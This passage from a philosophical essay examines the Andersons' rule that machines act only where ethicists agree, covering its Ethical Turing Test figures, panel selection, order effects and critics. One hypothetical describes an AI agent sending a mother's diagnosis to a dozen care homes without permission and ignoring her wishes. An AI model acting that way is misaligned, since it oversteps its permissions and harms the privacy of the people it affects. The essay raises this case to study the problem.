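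The resulting rule shows why experts still need to supervise. A condition about legality alone would have fitted all 16 verdicts, but the algorithm's rule also contains conditions on how many women, men and young people an action spares. The researchers say they are not defending these features as a basis for policy, and experts could exclude sex before the survey begins. Still, a German government commission had already prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age and gender, and the researchers call that prohibition difficult to argue against.

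The German commission also illustrates the problem that the method addresses. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then immediately allowed that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which left the hard case open. Awad and colleagues propose that citizens' preferences can break the tie when experts can't reach a consensus.

This substantially changes the consensus requirement, from agreement on what the cars should do to agreement on a policy of allowing them. Under the 2015 wording, a machine should not make a decision on which ethicists have no consensus, but under the new proposal, a car may do so if ethicists agree that the cars reduce harm and the public has voted on the disputed cases.

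Susan Anderson maintains that her new view fits her old position that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans give the cars their rules and remain accountable for the results. But this is true of every machine the Andersons have built. If supplying the principle counts as making the decision, an autonomous triage system in a hospital also leaves life-and-death decisions to humans, and her old position no longer rules anything out.

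Anderson could better limit the change by making the rarity of disputed cases part of her test. Awad and colleagues stress that the majority would decide only a tiny number of the situations a car might meet. Almost everything else a car does is uncontroversial, and if Anderson is right about safety, barring it would lead to many deaths. A triage system deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed would mainly face disputed choices, so a public vote would settle most of its ethics. With this condition, Anderson could accept the car and still reject the triage system, but she does not state it in the 2021 discussion.

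### Machines without a domain

Both versions of the rule depend on people knowing roughly what a machine will do. Susan Anderson made this assumption explicit in 2021, when she said that for the foreseeable future autonomous AI would probably work in particular domains, each with a limited number of ethically relevant features. The general-purpose AI agents of 2026 do not fit this description. One agent can write software, answer a company's mail and plan a funeral, and its developers do not know in advance which of these it will do.

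If the rule bars a machine from any domain where a disputed question might arise, it bars these agents altogether, since a user can ask them about anything. If it bars a machine only from making disputed decisions, an agent may do most of its work but has to recognize disputes. GenEth offers little help with that, because an ethicist has to specify a dilemma before the program can learn anything about it.

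The Andersons' design also depends on separating ethically significant goals from the steps that carry them out, which is harder with general-purpose agents. Their robot uses its principle to choose a goal, such as reminding a resident, and then carries it out through steps, such as walking across a room, that the Andersons do not consider ethically significant in themselves. A general-purpose agent can take steps that raise ethical questions and that nobody listed beforehand, even when ethicists would have no objection to the goal. For example, if a man asks an agent to find a care home for his mother, it might send her diagnosis to a dozen companies to get accurate prices, and leave her own wishes out of the inquiry to save time.

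A company could restore the boundaries by letting an agent compare care homes but requiring the son's approval before it shares medical information, and his mother's before it commits her to anything. This follows the rule's advice to keep a person in charge of disputed decisions, and it treats each permission as a small domain. But someone has to anticipate which permissions matter, and an agent that asks too often becomes much less useful.

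Michael Anderson had a more basic objection to the technology behind these agents. In the same 2021 discussion, he said that deep-learning systems develop as black boxes from data nobody has vetted, so it was hard to see how anyone could guarantee that they behave ethically. He thought people were unlikely to accept them without such a guarantee. He was wrong about acceptance, since people now use these systems every day, but their popularity doesn't resolve his doubt about guarantees. A language model can give reasons for what it did, but unlike GenEth, it doesn't provide a short principle that an ethicist could trace back to agreed cases.

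## Whether ethicists agree, and how anyone could tell

The consensus requirement is little use if ethicists rarely agree, or if nobody can tell when they do. The Andersons tried to measure agreement using what they call an Ethical Turing Test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, instead of defining intelligence. The Andersons likewise compare answers instead of defining "ethical". They give an ethicist a dilemma, ask which action is better, and check whether the answer matches the machine's. The machine passes if a "significant number" of answers match, but they don't say how many that is.

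### What the test found

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Seventeen questions repeated cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, and 11 were new. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that these ethicists reached a consensus on all 28.

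One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers matched the system's every time. The other four differed from it on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, which is still high.

Agreement looks weaker on individual questions. The 17 answers that differed from the system's fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have had two and five had one. None of these answers came from the project's ethicist. On those six questions, therefore, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the system's answer had a majority only because the project's ethicist agreed with it.

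| What counts as consensus | Questions that qualify |
|---|---|
| All five ethicists match the system | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| At least four of the five | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| At least three of the five | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| More than half of the four outside ethicists | 22 of 28 (79%) |

A bare majority is a very easy standard to meet. If a question has two possible answers, as GenEth's dilemmas do, five people will always produce a majority for one of them. The majority always supported GenEth's answer, which is to its credit, but most people would call a three-to-two vote a disagreement. If a robot could act on such a vote, two ethicists in five might think it was doing wrong, and the backlash Susan Anderson describes would be a real danger. Unanimity is too strict, since one ethicist with eccentric views could stop every robot from acting. Anderson and Anderson don't say where between the two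 they would set the standard.

The unanimous questions are the strongest part of the result. All four outside ethicists matched the system on 17 questions, whereas coin tosses would have produced about two such matches. But a panel this small can easily miss dissent. If one in five ethicists across the profession rejected the system's answer to a question, four picked at random would still all accept it about 41% of the time.

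Anderson and Anderson think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features. They may be right, but ethicists can also disagree about which features are relevant, and whoever rewords the questions would be making that choice for them.

The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma on which the Andersons had originally assumed a consensus. The test is a good reason not to assume consensus again, even in medicine.

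### Disagreement about theories and about cases

Philosophers disagree about ethical theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers polled professional philosophers, most of whom were not applied ethicists. Roughly a third of respondents favored each of the three main families of theory, which base ethics on duties, consequences or character. They agreed more about two trolley cases, although such cases are famous because they are hard. About 63% would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, and 13% would not. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, 56% would not push him and 22% would.

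Philosopher Colin Allen, whose earlier work inspired the Ethical Turing Test, suggests in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that ethics looks more divided than it is. He says philosophers gravitate toward hard cases because they can test theories against intuitions there, but he still finds "a surprising amount of agreement about practical ethics". For example, utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists agree that you shouldn't stab the stranger next to you on the train.

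In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use a similar point against critics who think moral machines would need universal agreement on a theory. They note that there is already broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of bioethics, which cover two of the areas where people have built early moral machines.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disagreement about theory rules out moral machines altogether. It helps the Andersons less, because their robots have to weigh principles against each other. Allen himself says there is plenty of room for disagreement about what counts as a harm and when causing one is acceptable.

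Ethicists' disagreements about theory may also extend to practice. Leah Pierson and colleagues surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States and reported in 2024 that their theoretical commitments predicted their views on practical issues. The survey included contested subjects such as abortion and medical aid in dying, so it doesn't show how often bioethicists would disagree about a reminder to take a pill. The Andersons' prediction concerns everyday cases like that, and their own small test remains the most direct evidence for it.

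### Who counts as an ethicist

A larger test would need a rule for choosing who takes part. Susan Anderson wants applied ethicists who know the domain, which is sensible but leaves many cases unclear. Allen co-wrote a well-known book on moral machines, yet he says in his interview that he is not an ethicist, and when he began writing on the subject he brought in a colleague who was. In eldercare, a panel might include philosophers who have never worked in a nursing home, or nurses who have served on ethics committees for twenty years but have no philosophy degree. There may be few experts in both ethics and search and rescue.

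The choice of ethicists matters because it can determine what they agree on. A manufacturer that wants its robot to report missed pills could consult five ethicists who have written in favor of reporting them. It could also do this without meaning to, by asking people it already knows. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, warn of "value imperialism", in which one group's values spread because a single algorithm runs in many machines. They are thinking mainly of programmers, but a panel of like-minded ethicists could have the same effect.

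Other fields have these problems too, and the usual remedies would help. Someone independent of the manufacturer could set the qualifications in advance, draw names at random from the people who qualify, and publish all the answers, including the dissenting ones. People would still argue about the qualifications. But if philosophers and experienced nurses gave the same answer, it wouldn't matter much which of them were the real ethicists. Disagreement between them would be a reason to keep the robot out of the decision.

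### Whether ethicists' intuitions are reliable

A well-chosen panel could agree and still be wrong. Hooker and Kim, among the few critics who discuss Anderson's rule directly, object to relying on intuition at all. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, they argue that irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's.

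For the claim about professionals, they cite a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. As they admit in a footnote, the review is about whether ethicists act on their ethical beliefs, and they infer from that that ethicists' intuitions are unreliable. The inference is weak because an ethicist who believes that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway may lack willpower, and her belief could still be correct.

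Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman produced better evidence in experiments published in 2012 and 2015. They gave philosophers and non-philosophers the same dilemmas, including trolley cases, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. In the later study, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on those issues, or among those who had to pause and think before answering.

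Requiring agreement gives some protection against order effects, but only if the ethicists see the cases in different orders. An ethicist whose verdict depends on which case came first will then often disagree with a colleague who saw another order, and the disputed case will drop out. Anderson and Anderson say they asked about the six driving cases in the order in which their paper presents them. If all five ethicists saw that order, it may have swayed them all in the same direction. Shuffling the questions for each ethicist would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

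Hooker and Kim also find it inconsistent to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human intuitions. But they overlook that the errors are different. Drivers crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and an ethicist thinking about a case at her desk has none of these problems.

They would rather derive a machine's rules from a test of consistency than from ethicists' intuitions. On their view, people act for reasons, and a person's plan is acceptable only if she can rationally believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone who shared them acted as she does. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because she would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and she could no longer get away with it, so her plan fails the test.

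But the test's result depends on how someone describes the reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren to avoid being late for an appointment with the boss. The plan passes under that narrow description, because the situation is rare and the city would put up with it. They say the driver's real reason is broader, that being on time is important, and the plan then fails. That seems right, but seeing this takes judgment, and two programmers might judge differently. Many philosophers also reject this kind of test as a foundation for ethics. Building a machine on it would avoid the need for agreement about cases, but would mean taking a side in a dispute about theory, where agreement is harder to find.

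Their last objection is that the Andersons' system gives no guidance when ethicists disagree. A machine may have to choose anyway, since "not making a choice is itself a choice". Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about a driverless car in an emergency, when there is no time to ask anyone. The Andersons can answer that their rule applies earlier, when people decide whether to put a machine in that position, for example by allowing driverless cars on the road. But keeping the cars off the road is also a choice, and Susan Anderson herself came to accept them because she expected them to cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

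### From agreed cases to new ones

The driving principle showed that agreement about the training cases does not settle what a machine should do in others. Cave and colleagues point out that many machines don't need to reason about ethics. If the only moral concern in a factory is that the machines stop when a person walks in, the designers can write that rule. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when designers can't list the situations in advance and ethicists can't supply a complete rule. But ethicists can't have agreed about situations that nobody has listed, so the Andersons' robots are most useful where they have to go beyond the recorded agreement.

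Eleven questions in the Ethical Turing Test checked whether agreement carries over to new cases. The two about driving closely resembled training cases. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, while in the training case he was far over it. In the other, he brakes for a bale of hay, as in a training case, but without the vehicle that was close behind him there. These are reasonable first steps, and the project's ethicist agreed with the system on every new question. But the overall agreement figure of 88% combines new questions with old ones, so it overstates the evidence that agreement carries over.

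Ethicists who reach the same verdict in one case for different reasons may disagree in other cases. Suppose an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use this example in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. The philosopher Erica Neely also thinks a care robot should probably refuse, but on the grounds that the person accepted some paternalism by agreeing to have the robot.

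If we recorded only their verdicts, this would look like a case on which they agree. But if the family had installed the robot without asking, Neely's reason for refusing would disappear, while the doctor's instruction would still stand. If the person were dying and wanted only to be comfortable, Neely says the harm to health would probably not matter. The Andersons might well agree, but we couldn't learn that from their verdict on the original case.

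Hooker and Kim imagine a company that could please the media and raise its share price by sending an innocent manager to prison, which would benefit ten thousand shareholders. They argue that the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This misreads the system, because GenEth's principles don't add up scores, and a strict enough minimum for autonomy would protect the manager however many people stood to gain. But if ethicists have judged only cases with one patient, their judgments don't establish whether the program should set that minimum.

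The best remedy is to look for cases where the ethicists' different reasons would lead to different verdicts, and to ask about those cases before deployment. GenEth already suggests what kind of case might refine a principle further. Recording why each ethicist reached a verdict would also help, since two people who agree for the same reason are more likely to agree next time. Neither precaution covers everything. Cave and colleagues note that a flaw in the training examples can produce an unacceptable principle, and that a small error becomes serious when every copy of a machine repeats it.

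### Contradictions and unknown truths

The Andersons say their approach "does not permit inconsistency" and that contradictions must be resolved as the system learns. Neely doubts that every contradiction can be resolved. She says every ethical theory has limits, and if one theory were settled, ethicists would have stopped arguing about which to follow. She also thinks perfect consistency is unnecessary, because we trust other people based on what they do most of the time and don't make them wait for ethicists to establish the correct principles before they act.

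The Andersons need to resolve only the contradictions among the cases they give the machine, not every contradiction in ethics, and they can leave out disputed cases. Neely's comparison with people is harder for them to answer, because it is a reason to doubt that machines should need a consensus at all. The best reply may be that a robot's principle could operate in thousands of homes, whereas an inconsistent nurse affects only one ward.

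A deeper problem is that some dilemmas may have no right answer for ethicists to find. Cave and colleagues explain this using total and partial orderings. In a total ordering, for any two actions, either one is better or they are exactly tied. If some values can't be measured against each other, the ordering is only partial, and some pairs of actions are not tied even though neither is better. One sign of this is that slightly improving one action doesn't make it the better choice. If telling the daughter and keeping the secret were exactly tied, a slightly kinder way of telling her would be better than keeping the secret. If it still seems no better, the two actions weren't tied.

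This is awkward for the Andersons because they follow Ross's theory, and Cave and colleagues name Ross as someone who thought that conflicts between duties may be impossible to resolve. The Andersons' robots treat two actions as tied when the principle ranks neither higher, which leaves no place for actions that can't be compared. The consensus requirement would keep a robot away from such a case if ethicists recognized it, but some might insist that there was a right answer and their colleagues had missed it.

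Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise a more general doubt about machine ethics. They argue that machines could be better moral reasoners than people only if there are moral truths to judge them by, and that machines' consistency would be a public good only if we knew those truths in advance. They say we don't, and that if a machine discovered new ones, we would have to accept them on trust.

In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas answers that this brings in philosophical skepticism where it doesn't belong. He argues that few of us would dismiss human rights and democratic law as fictions, so we already have a minimal consensus that machines should share. He adds that searching for absolute truths is more likely to breed intolerance than agreement. This is a good defense of the consensus requirement, which can be applied without settling whether the ethicists who agree are right.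 It gives less support to the Andersons' hope that machines will surpass us. A robot that stays within existing agreement could follow our best judgments more reliably than we do, but it couldn't safely act on its own moral discoveries until ethicists accepted them.

### Crowds and codes

Rzepka and Araki's plan to have robots learn from the web avoids the problem of small panels. They preferred imitating "millions, not a few" because they thought most people behave ethically without studying ethics. Their program would search for descriptions of a behavior, count the approving and disapproving words nearby, and place the behavior on a scale from good to bad.

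Millions of opinions show what people think better than five do, but a majority of them is not agreement. Word counts measure only what people write, and people write more about the nurse who betrayed a secret than about the hundreds who kept one. The web also contains little about unusual combinations of circumstances, where a robot most needs guidance.

In a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), Tatjana Kochetkova suggests using medical machines only where "robust medical consensus exists", at least until experts agree on more. The editors describe these as cases for which professional codes of conduct already exist. Kochetkova attributes a very similar rule to the Andersons, and she thinks agreed cases are common enough to make the machines worthwhile.

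Codes of ethics make consensus much easier to identify, because anyone can read them and a robot's manufacturer can't choose who writes them. But they tend to list duties without ranking them. According to the editors, medical codes cover both privacy and minimizing harm, and a robot that knows a patient has missed a pill has to choose between them.

A profession can also agree on something that ethicists later reject. Kochetkova recounts that doctors used to decide what was best for their patients and then tell them the decision. A medical robot that followed the professional consensus of that time would have done the same.
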